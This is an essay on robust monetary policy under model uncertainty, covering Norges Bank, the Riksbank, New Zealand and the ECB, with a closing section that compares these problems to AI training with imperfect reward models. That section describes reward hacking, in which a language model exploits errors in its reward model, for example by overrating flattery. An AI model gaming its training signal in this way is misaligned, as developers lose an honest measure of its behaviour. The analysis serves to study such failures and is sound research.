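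In June 2012 the policy rate was 1.5 per cent, underlying inflation was about 1.25 per cent and the output gap was about half a point. Inflation's distance from target contributed 1.56 to the loss, the output gap 0.19 and the policy rate's distance from its normal level 0.31. Raising the policy rate by one point would have reduced the interest-rate contribution by 0.20, but if it also lowered inflation by 0.08 points, the greater distance from the inflation target would have cancelled the gain. So the interest-rate term mattered most when the bank could raise its rate with little effect on inflation.

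This term also depends on the normal interest rate, which nobody can observe. If the normal rate was 2.5 per cent, the penalty in June 2012 should have been 0.05 instead of 0.31. The bank had already lowered its estimate because it expected interest rates to stay very low for years, and its policy rate did not reach 4 per cent again until 2023.

### What the new term replaced

Lund and Robstad (2012), in *Effects of a new monetary policy loss function in NEMO*, compare this loss function with the one the bank had used before. The old one gave the output gap a weight of 0.5. In place of the normal-rate term, it had

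0.25 × (policy rate − rate given by a simple rule)²

This term expressed an earlier criterion that the bank should explain any large and systematic departure from simple, robust interest rate rules. It protected the bank against relying too heavily on NEMO, whatever NEMO's faults might be.

The two terms can pull in opposite directions because a simple rule gives a lower rate when inflation falls, while the normal rate does not change. With a normal rate of 4 per cent and the figures for June 2012, Taylor's rule gives a policy rate of about 2.4 per cent, so either term would have pulled the actual rate of 1.5 per cent upwards. If inflation had dropped to 0.5 per cent, Taylor's rule would have given 1.25 per cent and pulled the rate down, while the normal-rate term would still have pulled it up.

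Lund and Robstad simulated a rise in productivity that lowers inflation by about half a point. With the new loss function, the bank cuts its rate less, inflation takes longer to return to target, and output stays closer to normal. They found the same pattern for all supply shocks in NEMO. The bank's response to demand shocks hardly changed, because the heavier weight on output made its rate moves larger and the normal-rate term made them smaller.

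The meaning of "robust" in the loss function had therefore largely changed, from guarding against errors anywhere in the model to guarding against a specific omission. NEMO did not capture any long-term damage that very low interest rates might do.

The bank's staff defended this as a precaution. In *Norges Bank's new monetary policy loss function*, Evjen and Kloster (2012) say that the change brought the formula into line with how the bank had acted since the financial crisis and did not alter policy. They show that credit and output in Norway had tended to rise and fall together since the late 1980s, which gives some support to the heavier weight on output. Their evidence from banks is weaker. They report a correlation above 0.9 between growth in commercial banks' assets and growth in their leverage, but they define leverage as assets divided by capital, so the two are bound to move together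 if capital changes slowly.

The evidence on whether low interest rates lead banks to take more risk was mixed. In a study of Spanish loans that Evjen and Kloster cite, banks lent more to borrowers with a bad credit history, or none, when monetary policy was loose. A Norwegian study found no increase in risk-taking, but its aggregate data could have hidden changes at individual banks. Evjen and Kloster conclude that while the effects of very low rates remain uncertain, it may be wise to put some weight on avoiding them. They quote Woodford, who argues that a central bank needn't predict when a crisis will happen, only recognise when the risk has increased. That is true, but the bank also needs to know how far a higher rate would reduce the risk. Evjen and Kloster do not estimate this, so we can't tell whether 0.05 is a sensible weight.

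### Using a simple rule as a check

The term that Norges Bank dropped had better support from research on robustness. Ilbas, Røisland and Sveen (2012), in *Robustifying optimal monetary policy using simple rules as cross-checks*, studied a bank that minimises

(1 − θ) × ordinary loss + θ × (policy rate − rate given by a simple rule)²

With θ = 0, the bank does whatever is best in its main model, and with θ = 1, it follows the simple rule mechanically. For values in between, it uses all the information in its model but needs a stronger reason to move further from the rule.

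Policymakers do sometimes reason like this. In early 1995 the Federal Reserve's staff suggested raising the policy rate by 1.5 points to 7 per cent. Janet Yellen said she did not disagree with the staff's strategy, but pointed out that Taylor's rule and other rules gave a rate in the 5 per cent range, where the rate already was. The committee raised it to 6 per cent.

Ilbas and colleagues used three models of the American economy, estimated on the same data. The bank's main model is the forward-looking Smets–Wouters model. The other two are the backward-looking Rudebusch–Svensson model and a model by Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore, in which people look partly ahead and partly back. The best policy in the main model changes interest rates slowly and persistently, which makes the Rudebusch–Svensson economy unstable. The instability disappears if the bank puts a weight of about 0.35 or more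 on Taylor's rule. The loss in the main model rises only a little until the weight exceeds about 0.6.

The best weight depends on which simple rule the bank uses as its check:

| Simple rule | Best weight θ |
|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | about 0.55 |
| Rule with the lowest average loss in the two rivals | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Minimax rule for the two rivals | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The best weight on Taylor's rule was about the same whether the bank minimised its largest loss or its expected loss, calculated with a probability of one half on the main model and a quarter on each rival. Taylor's rule also gave almost as much protection as the rule designed for the two rivals. The minimax rule usually gave less protection for the same increase in loss in the main model. It adjusts interest rates nearly as slowly as the main model's own policy, so the bank has to give it a large weight to correct that slowness.

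These results depend heavily on the Rudebusch–Svensson model. Outcomes in the Fuhrer–Moore model are tolerable at every weight, so a bank that considered it the only plausible alternative to its own model would have little reason to insure against it.

Mæhlum (2012), in *Robustifying optimal monetary policy in Norway*, found a similar problem in Norway. The best policy in NEMO makes the economy unstable in NAM, a Norwegian model without forward-looking behaviour. In NAM, interest rates affect output only after a delay, and growth in one quarter tends to reverse in the next. A bank that reacts strongly to high output therefore tightens just as output is falling anyway. A small weight on Taylor's rule was enough to prevent this instability. But following the rule mechanically produced losses 25 per cent above the best achievable in NEMO and 136 per cent above it in a smaller forward-looking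 model.

In *The golden interest rule*, Hoen (2012) looked for a simple rule that would perform better across five Norwegian models, three of them versions of NEMO. The recommended rule adjusts the policy rate gradually, but eventually raises it by 3 points for each point of inflation and 1.5 for each point of the output gap. That is twice the response to inflation in Taylor's rule and three times the response to the output gap. Mæhlum and Hoen wrote their studies as master's theses within a research project at the bank, which referred to both when it published its own "model-robust" rule.

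Norges Bank had already taken the simple-rule term out of its loss function when Ilbas and colleagues issued their paper in December 2012. It kept simple rules as checks and published them next to its forecast, where any differences would be visible.

### March 2013

They disagreed the following spring. In March 2013 the policy rate was 1.5 per cent, and underlying inflation had been between 1 and 1½ per cent over the previous year, well below the target. Output was slightly above normal and unemployment was low. Household debt was almost double disposable income, and both debt and house prices were growing faster than incomes. In 2010, 11 per cent of households owed more than five times their disposable income, compared with fewer than 8 per cent before Norway's banking crisis of the early 1990s.

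Norges Bank's *Monetary Policy Report with financial stability assessment* (2013) shows how each criterion affected the interest rate path. If the bank had cared only about inflation, it would have cut its rate sharply and kept it near zero for some time. Concern for output made the path somewhat higher, and robustness raised it further. The bank then used judgement to set the published path above the model's, because it thought the model's formula did not fully capture the risk from household debt. The charts show these differences, but the bank did not give a figure for the total.

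The bank then compared its path with several other guides:

| Guide | Compared with the bank's path |
|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | somewhat higher |
| Model-robust rule | lower |
| Rule that follows changes in the gap with foreign interest rates | lower |
| The bank's own past behaviour | mostly lower, with the path in the upper part of the estimated range |
| Market interest rates | in line |

The model-robust rule gave a lower rate because it responds strongly to inflation. With a normal rate of 4 per cent, inflation at 1.25 per cent and an output gap of half a point, Hoen's coefficients eventually lead to a policy rate of 1 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent under Taylor's. The bank also adjusted its rules for risk premiums in the money market. The two parts of the robustness criterion therefore conflicted, because the bank's preferred rule for guarding against a faulty model suggested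 a lower rate, while guarding against financial imbalances suggested a higher one. The bank gave more weight to financial imbalances.

That was a defensible choice, but calling it robustness made it harder to understand. The insurance also had a visible drawback. Norges Bank forecast that inflation would still be only 2 per cent in 2016, half a point below target, and said it would now accept a slower return to the target. But it expected output to stay at or above normal throughout, so it was not forecasting that the higher rate would cause a recession. The bank also published a separate path for each criterion, which let outsiders see what it was giving up. The Federal Reserve had not done this with its deflation insurance.

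The bank was willing to set its policy rate below the normal rate. After oil prices collapsed, it cut the policy rate in steps to 0.5 per cent by March 2016. In 2018 the government lowered the inflation target to 2 per cent and added the aim of counteracting financial imbalances to the bank's mandate. This was clearer, because the bank no longer had to present financial stability as an aspect of robustness. Outsiders also review the bank's reasoning. A committee appointed by the Centre for Monetary Economics (2025) examined the arguments behind the bank's decisions in 2024, and the finance ministry uses these reviews when it reports to parliament.

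### The Swedish dispute

The Riksbank raised its policy rate from 0.25 per cent in July 2010 to 2 per cent a year later. Unemployment was around 8 per cent for much of this period and the following years, so Sweden had much less room than Norway to slow its economy as insurance. Svensson voted for lower rates. Inflation then fell well below the 2 per cent target, the Riksbank began cutting in December 2011, and by February 2015 the rate was below zero.

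Svensson argued that interest rates are the wrong tool for preventing financial crises. Mortgage limits and bank capital requirements act on debt more directly, and they let the central bank concentrate on inflation and employment. But Evjen and Kloster report that he thought the bank should take threats to financial stability into account if the policy rate is its only tool. They reply that the other tools may not remove the danger completely, in which case monetary policy could still help. Svensson also warned that tighter policy could make debt harder to bear. Most household debt is fixed in money terms, so if prices end up 2 per cent lower than borrowers expected, the real value of what they owe is about 2 per cent higher.

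In a 2017 paper, Svensson weighed the harm from higher interest rates against the benefits. The Riksbank had estimated that raising the rate by one percentage point for a year increases unemployment by about half a point. The higher rate may also slow the growth of debt and so make a crisis less likely. Svensson assumed that a crisis would add 5 points to unemployment, and found that the harm far exceeded the benefits.

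A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance of a crisis, in which excess unemployment is 5 points, and the loss is the square of excess unemployment. Without the higher rate, the expected loss is 0.06 × 5² = 1.5. With it, unemployment is half a point higher in either case, so the loss is 0.5² = 0.25 in normal times and 5.5² = 30.25 in a crisis. The higher rate must reduce the chance of a crisis from 6 to about 4.2 per cent to break even. Using the historical relation between debt and crises, Svensson estimated a far smaller reduction.

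Higher rates do much of their harm because the crisis, if it comes, hits an economy that the bank has already weakened. If unemployment in a crisis were 5 points too high whatever the bank had done, the bank would break even by reducing the chance of a crisis to about 5 per cent. The severity of the crisis matters too. If it added 10 points to unemployment instead of 5, the bank would break even by reducing the chance to about 5.2 per cent. Supporters of higher rates therefore have a stronger case if crises do much more damage than Svensson assumed, for instance by lowering output permanently.

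Minimax would not support higher interest rates as insurance, because the worst outcome remains possible and the insurance makes it worse. It would not have favoured the Federal Reserve's insurance against deflation for the same reason. The case for higher rates depends on probabilities, which Svensson was asking the Riksbank to state.

Riksbank officials replied that they had raised rates mainly because the economy was recovering strongly and they expected inflation to be close to target. The record of the December 2010 meeting partly supports this. Ilbas and colleagues quote Svante Öberg, another deputy governor, who found a rate of 1.25 per cent "slightly uncomfortable" when growth was above 5 per cent and inflation was around 2. He added that a traditional Taylor rule would give 3 to 4 per cent. His argument is based on inflation and output, with a simple rule as a check, and does not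 depend on household debt. If this was the main reason for the increases, the Riksbank's mistake was largely in its forecasts, and Svensson's calculation does not settle whether the decisions were reasonable at the time.

But the Riksbank also cited household debt as a reason not to set rates lower, and argued that its models understated the harm a fall in house prices could do. Svensson's calculation does apply to that argument. A central bank may reasonably distrust an estimate of crisis risk based on past averages, but then it should say how much it expects a higher rate to reduce that risk. Sweden's later experience cannot provide that figure, because the country had no banking crisis either after the increases or during the years of negative rates.

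### Later evidence on preventing crises

Later historical research has supported Svensson's case against raising rates during a boom. In 2021 Moritz Schularick, Lucas ter Steege and Felix Ward published a study of financial booms in advanced economies since the nineteenth century. They found that unexpected rate increases during booms in credit and asset prices were more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one. This result is less favorable to the policy than Svensson's, in which higher rates made a crisis slightly less likely.

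Later evidence gives stronger support to Norges Bank's worry about long periods of low rates. In 2023 Schularick, Maximilian Grimm, Òscar Jordà and Alan Taylor found that crises became considerably more likely some years after monetary policy had been loose for a long time. Credit growth and overheated asset prices seemed to explain much of the link.

The two findings are compatible if low rates encourage debt to build up and a sudden increase then makes that debt harder to repay. In that case, a central bank can reduce the risk by not keeping rates very low for years, but it has to act before debts are high. A small, steady pull towards a normal rate works better for this than a sharp increase late in a boom. By March 2013, however, Norwegian households were already heavily in debt. Norges Bank held its rate at 1.5 per cent and planned to raise it only gradually from the following spring,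 which at least avoided a sudden shock to borrowers.

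## New Zealand and the euro area after 2020: from fear of deflation to fear of inflation

Norges Bank and the Riksbank had kept their rates higher because they feared that debt might cause harm years later. In 2020 the pandemic shut down much of the world economy within weeks, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand and the ECB eased policy sharply because they feared deflation. By late 2022 both feared that high inflation would last, and they were raising rates faster than at any time since the late 1990s.

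The table gives each bank's policy rate at the end of the month and inflation over the previous year, in per cent. The ECB's policy rate is the rate it pays commercial banks on overnight deposits. The ECB aims for inflation of 2 per cent, and New Zealand aims for 1 to 3 per cent.

| | New Zealand: rate | New Zealand: inflation | Euro area: rate | Euro area: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.3 |
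| December 2021 | 0.75 | 5.9 | −0.50 | 5.0 |
| September 2022 | 3.00 | 7.2 | 0.75 | 9.9 |
| September 2023 | 5.50 | 5.6 | 4.00 | 4.3 |
| September 2024 | 5.25 | 2.2 | 3.50 | 1.7 |
| June 2025 | 3.25 | 2.7 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

### "Least regrets" in 2020

In March 2020 New Zealand's monetary policy committee cut its rate by 0.75 points to 0.25 per cent and promised to keep it there for at least a year. Commercial banks' systems were not ready for a negative rate, so the committee turned to buying government bonds, which pushes down long-term interest rates. In May it raised the limit on these purchases from 33 to 60 billion New Zealand dollars. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Large Scale Asset Purchases expanded* (2020) reports that members wanted a "least regrets" policy, "delivering stimulus sooner rather than later", because they thought doing too little was worse than doing too much.

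Christian Hawkesby, a member of the committee, later explained in a speech with Dunstan and Parata, *A least regrets approach to uncertainty*, that the committee had feared a long recession that would feed on itself, as weak household and business finances and falling asset prices held back the recovery. Workers who lost their jobs might never return to work. Inflation had been below 2 per cent for about a decade, so people might come to expect very low inflation or deflation, and with the policy rate near its lower bound, the bank would have had little power to respond. In the scenarios the bank published that May, unemployment reached between 8 and 12 per cent and inflation stayed below 1 per cent for an extended period.

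Hawkesby and colleagues describe least regrets as a "language" that complemented the forecasts and that the committee did not mean to apply in a "rigid or formulaic" way. The committee did not calculate regret in Savage's sense, which would have required the loss from each policy in each scenario, including at least one scenario where the stimulus turned out to be too large. The most optimistic of the three scenarios it discussed in May 2020 was the baseline, which itself had an unprecedented fall in output and jobs. Members mentioned that the economy might recover sooner and that disrupted supply chains might keep inflation higher than expected, but they agreed that these possibilities were not material enough to change the balance of risks.

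A small example, with invented losses, shows why the missing scenario matters:

| Policy | Loss in a slump | Loss in a quick recovery | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate easing | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong easing for a fixed period | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Strong easing with an exit clause | 7 | 3 | **1** |

The exit clause makes the easing a little less effective in a slump, because people know the bank may withdraw it. If the bank considers only the slump, strong easing for a fixed period has no regret. If it also considers a quick recovery, minimax regret favours the exit clause. Expected loss also favours the exit clause if the probability of a slump is between a quarter and two thirds. Above that range, strong easing for a fixed period is best, and below it, moderate easing is best. In May 2020 a bank could reasonably have put the probability above two thirds, and I can see no serious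 case that New Zealand should have eased gently. By early 2021 a probability that high was much harder to defend.

### Slow to change course

The committee was slow to move away from its first fear. In November 2020 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2020) still expected unemployment to keep rising and inflation to stay near the bottom of its band, and thought policy would have to remain stimulatory "for a long time". That month it also announced a programme of loans to commercial banks that would run until December 2022. In February 2021, although the economy was doing better than it had feared, the committee restated its least-regret choice, which was to keep the stimulus until it was confident of sustainably meeting its inflation and employment objectives.

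This rule guards against withdrawing stimulus too early, but not against withdrawing it too late. According to Hawkesby and colleagues, interest rates take 18 to 24 months to have their full effect. A central bank that waits until it is confident that inflation is back at target will therefore still be stimulating the economy well after that point.

In May 2021 the committee signalled that rates would have to rise, and in July it stopped buying bonds. It was ready to raise its rate in August, but the country went into lockdown the night before the announcement. In the September speech on least regrets, Hawkesby said the bank should take large steps quickly when risks are heavily skewed and threaten its mandate, and small, considered steps when risks are balanced. The committee judged the risks to be balanced at the time. BloombergQuint's *RBNZ's Hawkesby Quashes Bets on Aggressive Rate Hike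 in October* reports that investors cut their estimate of the chance of a half-point increase from 35 per cent to zero after the speech. Sharon Zollner, an economist at ANZ Bank, remarked that monetary policy had always eased quickly and tightened slowly.

The committee raised its rate by a quarter of a point in each of October, November and February, but inflation was rising much faster. In June 2020 the policy rate was 1.25 points below inflation over the previous year, and in February 2022 it was 4.9 points below. People expected less inflation than they had just experienced, so the real rate they faced had probably fallen by less than these figures imply. But even after the first three increases, policy was almost certainly looser in real terms than at the height of the crisis.

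In a February 2022 speech, the governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, Adrian Orr, said that the path of least regrets had reversed. The committee now had to make sure that inflation and expected inflation did not stay above target, he said, because anything less risked "spiralling long-term economic costs". The bank began raising its policy rate in half-point steps in April, and the rate peaked at 5.5 per cent in May 2023. New Zealand had started raising rates earlier than most; when Orr spoke, the American, Australian and euro-area policy rates were still at their pandemic lows.

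### What the reviews found

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand reviewed its own record in November 2022, when the latest inflation figure was 7.2 per cent for the September quarter. *In retrospect* judges the easing "largely warranted" and concludes, with hindsight, that tightening should have begun earlier in 2021. The committee could have bought fewer bonds, stopped buying them sooner or raised its rate earlier. It had known in 2020 that there might be some "policy regret", and had thought high inflation would be easier to deal with than deflation and depression. According to the review, the loan programme could also have included an early termination clause, although this might have made it less effective. The bank kept its promise and went on lending until December 2022, when its policy rate was 4.25 per cent.

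In September 2025 the bank published further work on the tightening. In *Simulating the effects of different monetary policy settings after COVID-19*, Cherry and Kendall used the bank's forecasting model to estimate the effects of other interest rates. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Strong progress made on post-COVID-19 recommendations for monetary policy* (2025) reports that earlier or faster increases would have made inflation only slightly lower in 2022, and that keeping inflation within the band throughout would probably have damaged the economy more than the 2008 financial crisis did.

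The second finding concerns a policy that hardly anyone was demanding. A more useful comparison is with a bank that started raising interest rates six months earlier. With a delay of 18 to 24 months, an increase in April 2021 would have had its full effect between October 2022 and April 2023, so 2022 is the wrong year to judge it by. Most of the benefit would have come later, perhaps as a lower peak in interest rates. The simulation also relies on a model from the bank whose forecasts had missed the rise in inflation.

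An outside review, published in September 2026, was harsher. It was written by Athanasios Orphanides, whose research had traced the errors of the 1970s, and David Archer, a former assistant governor. They found that the economy "overheated to an historically extreme degree", as quoted in 1News' *Reserve Bank too slow to lift rates in Covid boom* (2026). They praised the first response, but found that policy took a year to adjust after the stimulus had achieved its purpose. According to a summary by the political blogger Farrar (2026), *What the Reserve Bank got wrong and right with the Covid-19 response*, they also found that the bank and the commercial banks were poorly prepared for interest rates near zero. This matters because the measures used instead of a negative rate were harder to reverse. The government put the losses on the bond purchases at about 10.3 billion dollars (B2B News,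 2026), and house prices rose by 30 per cent in a year.

The reviews disagree about the role of the bank's mandate, which a Labour government had widened to include employment as well as inflation. Orphanides and Archer thought the wider mandate was one of several factors that steered the committee away from price stability. The bank said in its 2022 review that the two objectives never conflicted in those years, but in 2025 its chief economist, Paul Conway, said that tightening earlier could have conflicted with the employment objective. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the conflict was in the committee's forecasts, which showed job losses that never came. A National Party finance minister commissioned the outside review and released it about six weeks before an election, and Labour questioned her motives. But the bank had already accepted the review's main criticism, that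 it had tightened too late.

### The ECB's guidance in 2021

The ECB had even less room to cut than New Zealand, since its policy rate was already −0.5 per cent when the pandemic began. It relied on bond purchases and raised the limit on its pandemic programme from 750 billion euros in March 2020 to 1,850 billion that December.

The lower bound gives a bank a reason to ignore Brainard's advice. Suppose a bank can cut by at most two points, and the economy is equally likely to need a cut of one point or three. The loss each year is the square of the error. Each point of shortfall in the first cut also lowers expected inflation by half a point, so the economy needs a cut half a point larger the next year. If the bank cuts by two points at once, its expected loss is 1 in the first year and about 1.1 in the second. If it begins with one point, its expected loss is 2 in each year. Without the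 lower bound, the bank could fully correct either mistake in the second year, but with it, the bank can be sure of correcting only a cut that was too large.

In July 2021 the ECB built this argument into its strategy. When interest rates were near their lower bound, it would take "especially forceful or persistent" measures, and it accepted that inflation might then be moderately above target for a while. Two weeks later it applied the strategy to its guidance on interest rates. It would not raise them until it saw inflation reaching 2 per cent well before the end of its forecast period and staying there, and until underlying inflation had also risen enough. The ECB had reason to fear raising rates too soon. It had raised them twice in 2011, as the euro area was heading into recession, and reversed both increases by the end of that year.

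The ECB's conditions for raising rates depended on its forecast, and its staff assumed that inflation would fade quickly. In December 2021 inflation was 5 per cent, but they predicted an average of 3.2 per cent for 2022 and 1.8 per cent for both 2023 and 2024. On those numbers the bank had no grounds to raise rates and would, if anything, undershoot its target. Actual inflation in 2022 was 8.4 per cent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of the error, but the guidance did not protect against misjudging how long inflation would last, whatever the cause. The ECB had also said that it would stop adding to its bond holdings before it raised rates, which delayed the rise further. It declared the conditions met in June 2022 and raised its rate from −0.5 per cent to zero in July, when inflation was 8.9 per cent.

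### Schnabel's case for forceful tightening

Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, argued for faster action at the Federal Reserve's conference in Jackson Hole on 27 August 2022. *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (Schnabel, 2022) describes two paths. A central bank on the path of caution treats monetary policy as the wrong tool for a supply shock and responds mildly. A central bank on the path of determination responds forcefully, even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment. Schnabel called the second path the "robust control" approach because it reduces the risk of very bad outcomes later, and she gave three reasons for choosing it.

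The first was uncertainty about inflation persistence. Schnabel relied on Söderström's work and on Walsh's advice to act as if inflation were persistent. On this view, it hardly matters whether demand or supply caused the inflation. The bank should pay more attention to actual inflation and less to forecasts, and should give little guidance about future rates beyond their general direction. This in effect rejected the ECB's approach of the year before.

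The second ground was credibility. The median euro-area consumer now expected inflation of almost 3 per cent three years ahead. The mean was higher because a minority expected far more, and it had risen from 3 to almost 5 per cent in a year. Professional forecasters' average long-term forecast was 2.2 per cent, a record. Schnabel was most worried by people who understood finance and helped to set wages and prices, since they had raised their expectations by more than others and would be less likely to lower them if inflation dipped. One possible reason was that they thought the ECB had been too slow.

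The third was the damage that acting late could do. Schnabel argued that if high inflation became entrenched, bringing it down would reduce output and employment more than it had in the early 1980s. Spending had become less sensitive to interest rates, partly because firms invest more in software, brands and other intangible assets and borrow less to do so. The Phillips curve had also become flatter, and inflation depended more on global conditions that no single central bank controls.

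This last ground depends on the second. When the Phillips curve is flat, reducing inflation requires a large loss of output, and that applies to today's inflation as well as to entrenched inflation. In Barlevy's example with a cost shock and an uncertain slope, the minimax bank accepted nearly all of the extra inflation for this reason. A flat curve therefore strengthens the case for early tightening only if tightening works by keeping expectations down. Suppose early tightening reduces output by 1 per cent of a year's total and makes it less likely that two extra points of inflation become entrenched. At the central euro-area slope, removing those two points later would mean losing 5.9 per cent of a year's output, so early tightening is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by at least 17 percentage points. At the flattest slope in the range, the later loss is 25 per cent, and a reduction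 of 4 points is enough.

Schnabel's speech contains no calculation of this kind, no set of models and no worst case. Schnabel used "robust control" as a name for a conclusion that some of the literature supports. Onatski and Stock, and separately Giannoni, whom Schnabel cited for it, found stronger responses in most of their cases but not all. Two days after the speech, Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, argued instead for a steady series of smaller steps.

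On 8 September the ECB raised its rate by 0.75 points, then its largest increase ever, and a year later the rate reached 4 per cent. This was fast but hardly extreme, since Taylor's rule would have given about 5.5 per cent for the inflation of September 2023, assuming a normal rate of 2 per cent and output at its normal level. A bank with no doubts about its model could have raised its rate as much as the ECB did, or more. Schnabel's argument mainly removed a reason for holding back.

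### Why inflation fell

Euro-area inflation fell from a peak of 10.6 per cent in October 2022 to 2.9 per cent a year later. Energy accounted for almost 6 of those 7.7 points, since rising energy prices had contributed about 4.4 points to the peak and falling ones were subtracting about 1.5 by October 2023. The European Central Bank's higher interest rates had little to do with the fall in gas prices.

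Inflation without energy and food fell much more slowly, from 5.0 per cent to 4.2 over the same twelve months and to 2.7 by September 2024. Services inflation was still about 4 per cent at the end of 2024. Monetary policy probably did more here, though part of the decline came from the energy shock fading from other prices. In 2023 ECB staff used three models to estimate that the tightening would lower inflation by an average of about 2 percentage points over 2023 to 2025. If that is right, inflation in 2024 would have been above 4 per cent without the tightening, instead of 2.4. The estimate is quite uncertain, because the models differed considerably and models of this kind had just failed to predict the largest rise in inflation in the euro's history.

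The euro area lost less output than Schnabel's third ground might suggest. Growth was below 1 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, but unemployment fell gradually to a little over 6 per cent. A supporter of forceful tightening can say that the ECB avoided larger losses by acting before inflation became entrenched, while a sceptic can say that inflation was never going to become entrenched. Forecasters' long-term inflation expectations returned to 2 per cent, which is consistent with both views.

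Bringing inflation down hurt New Zealand's economy more than the euro area's. The IMF's *New Zealand 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) says tight policy helped return inflation to target but reduced growth. Inflation returned to the band in September 2024, and unemployment rose from 3.2 per cent at the end of 2021 to 5.3 per cent in September 2025. The most likely reason is that New Zealand had more of the kind of inflation that interest rates have to remove. The figures in Orr's speech put its output gap at 1.6 per cent in early 2022, against −0.6 per cent in the euro area. The government had provided support worth around 20 per cent of a year's output on top of the monetary stimulus. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Post-COVID-19 inflation and monetary tightening* notes that domestic price pressures were quite persistent even as inflation fell.

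The delay in raising rates probably did more damage in New Zealand, where policy had helped to overheat the economy, than in the euro area, where most of the inflation came from energy. The ECB started raising rates nine months after New Zealand's central bank, and from a lower level, yet inflation returned to target at about the same time in both economies. This was partly luck, because the ECB's policy would have looked much worse if gas had stayed at its August 2022 price.

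### Persistence since 2025

In June 2025 the ECB revised its strategy. In 2021 it had promised forceful or persistent action against the danger of inflation staying too low when interest rates were near their lower bound. It now promises such action against large and sustained departures from the target in either direction. This corrects the asymmetry but does not adopt Schnabel's advice to assume that inflation is persistent.

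Both banks soon faced another energy shock, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's April speech, *Global shockwaves to Kiwi shores*, puts underlying inflation at 2.4 per cent and promises vigilance against more lasting price pressures. In December 2021 the ECB relied on a single forecast and wrongly assumed that inflation would fade quickly. It no longer relies on a single forecast, but the energy-price scenarios in Lane's 2026 outlook do not test that assumption.

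## What AI developers can use: training and release decisions

Companies that develop AI models also rely on measures they know to be partly wrong. They train a model to score well on a formula that only approximates what people want, and they decide whether to release it using tests that may miss its worst behaviour. AI researchers describe some training methods as protection against an adversary or a worst case. The parallels with monetary policy are inferences, strongest in training, where the mathematics is close to Hansen and Sargent's, and weaker in release decisions.

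### Training on an imperfect score

A language model first learns to predict text. To make it more helpful, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model can then score any answer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

This works only up to a point. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes how answer quality usually stops improving after some amount of training and eventually falls, even though the reward model fits the human choices it learned from. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking when the language model exploits errors in the reward model. The trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down in a similar way once governments tried to exploit it.

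A central bank knows that it wants inflation of 2 per cent but doubts its model of how to get there. An important difference is that an AI developer doubts whether its score measures what it wants, like a central bank that isn't sure its price index measures the cost of living.

### The penalty that acts as an adversary

Developers often limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point, the model as it was before this stage of training. The usual penalty is based on relative entropy and is known as the KL penalty:

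score = average reward − λ × relative entropy of the trained model from the starting model

A larger λ keeps the trained model closer to where it began. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising this score is the same as preparing for an adversary who alters the rewards. The adversary subtracts an amount d from the reward for each answer, and d can be negative. The only limit is that

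average of exp(d / λ) over the starting model's answers ≤ 1

An adversary who cuts the reward for some answers must therefore raise it for others. If the trained model gives an answer with probability p and the starting model gives it with probability q, the most harmful permitted cut is λ log(p/q). The average of this cut over the trained model's answers is λ times the relative entropy, which is the penalty. The penalised score is therefore the lowest average reward the model could earn under any permitted alteration.

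Suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 2 and 0, and the starting model gives each half the time.

| λ | Chance of the better-scoring answer after training | Adversary's cut to its reward | Adversary's addition to the other reward | Both rewards afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.34 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

In each row, the adversary makes the two rewards equal, so the developer would gain nothing by changing the probabilities further. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulated maze, where an agent earned 5 points for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. With a strong penalty, the agent could withstand larger cuts in its rewards, but its penalised score was lower.

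The penalty protects well against a reward model that overrates unusual answers, but poorly against one that overrates common ones. The limit on the adversary means that it can never lower the reward for an answer by more than λ log(1/q), where q is the probability that the starting model gives that answer. This maximum is 6.9λ for an answer the starting model gives once in a thousand times, but only 0.69λ for one it gives half the time. If the starting model already flatters users in half its answers, and the reward model overrates flattery by 3 points, a penalty with λ = 1 covers less than a quarter of the error.

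It also differs from Hansen and Sargent's game in how it affects action. Their adversary distorts a model of the economy, and the bank in the earlier example responded by moving its interest rate more. Here the adversary takes the most reward from the answers whose probability training has raised most, so doubt always leads to a smaller change from the starting model, as in Brainard's problem. A smaller change is cautious only if the starting model is safe. A developer who uses the penalty may also not have a worst case in mind, since Brekelmans and colleagues list other reasons for using it, such as making training easier.

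### Several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and score each answer by the lowest of their ratings. This is minimax with a list of rival models. With invented scores for three answers, it works like this:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7.0** | **7** |

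Averaging the scores favours A over B, while the worst-case rule favours B. Perhaps A contains a confident false statement that only the third model marks down. Sims's check on minimax applies here too. If the developer splits the remaining probability evenly between the first two models, B has the higher expected score only if the third model has a probability above 45 per cent. The worst-case rule also assumes that the models use the same scale. If the third model scores everything lower than the other two, it alone determines the choice, much as the economy that was hardest to stabilise determined the minimax interest rate rule.

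Answer C wins under both rules, but suppose it wins because all three models share a flaw, such as a bias toward long, orderly answers. Its worst-case score would then be high too, and would not reveal the flaw. The economists' models with rational expectations also shared errors, but economists were choosing only a few coefficients for an interest rate rule, while training searches much more widely. If one answer in 200 exploits the shared flaw, a developer who picks the best of 8 answers will find one about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the best of 500.

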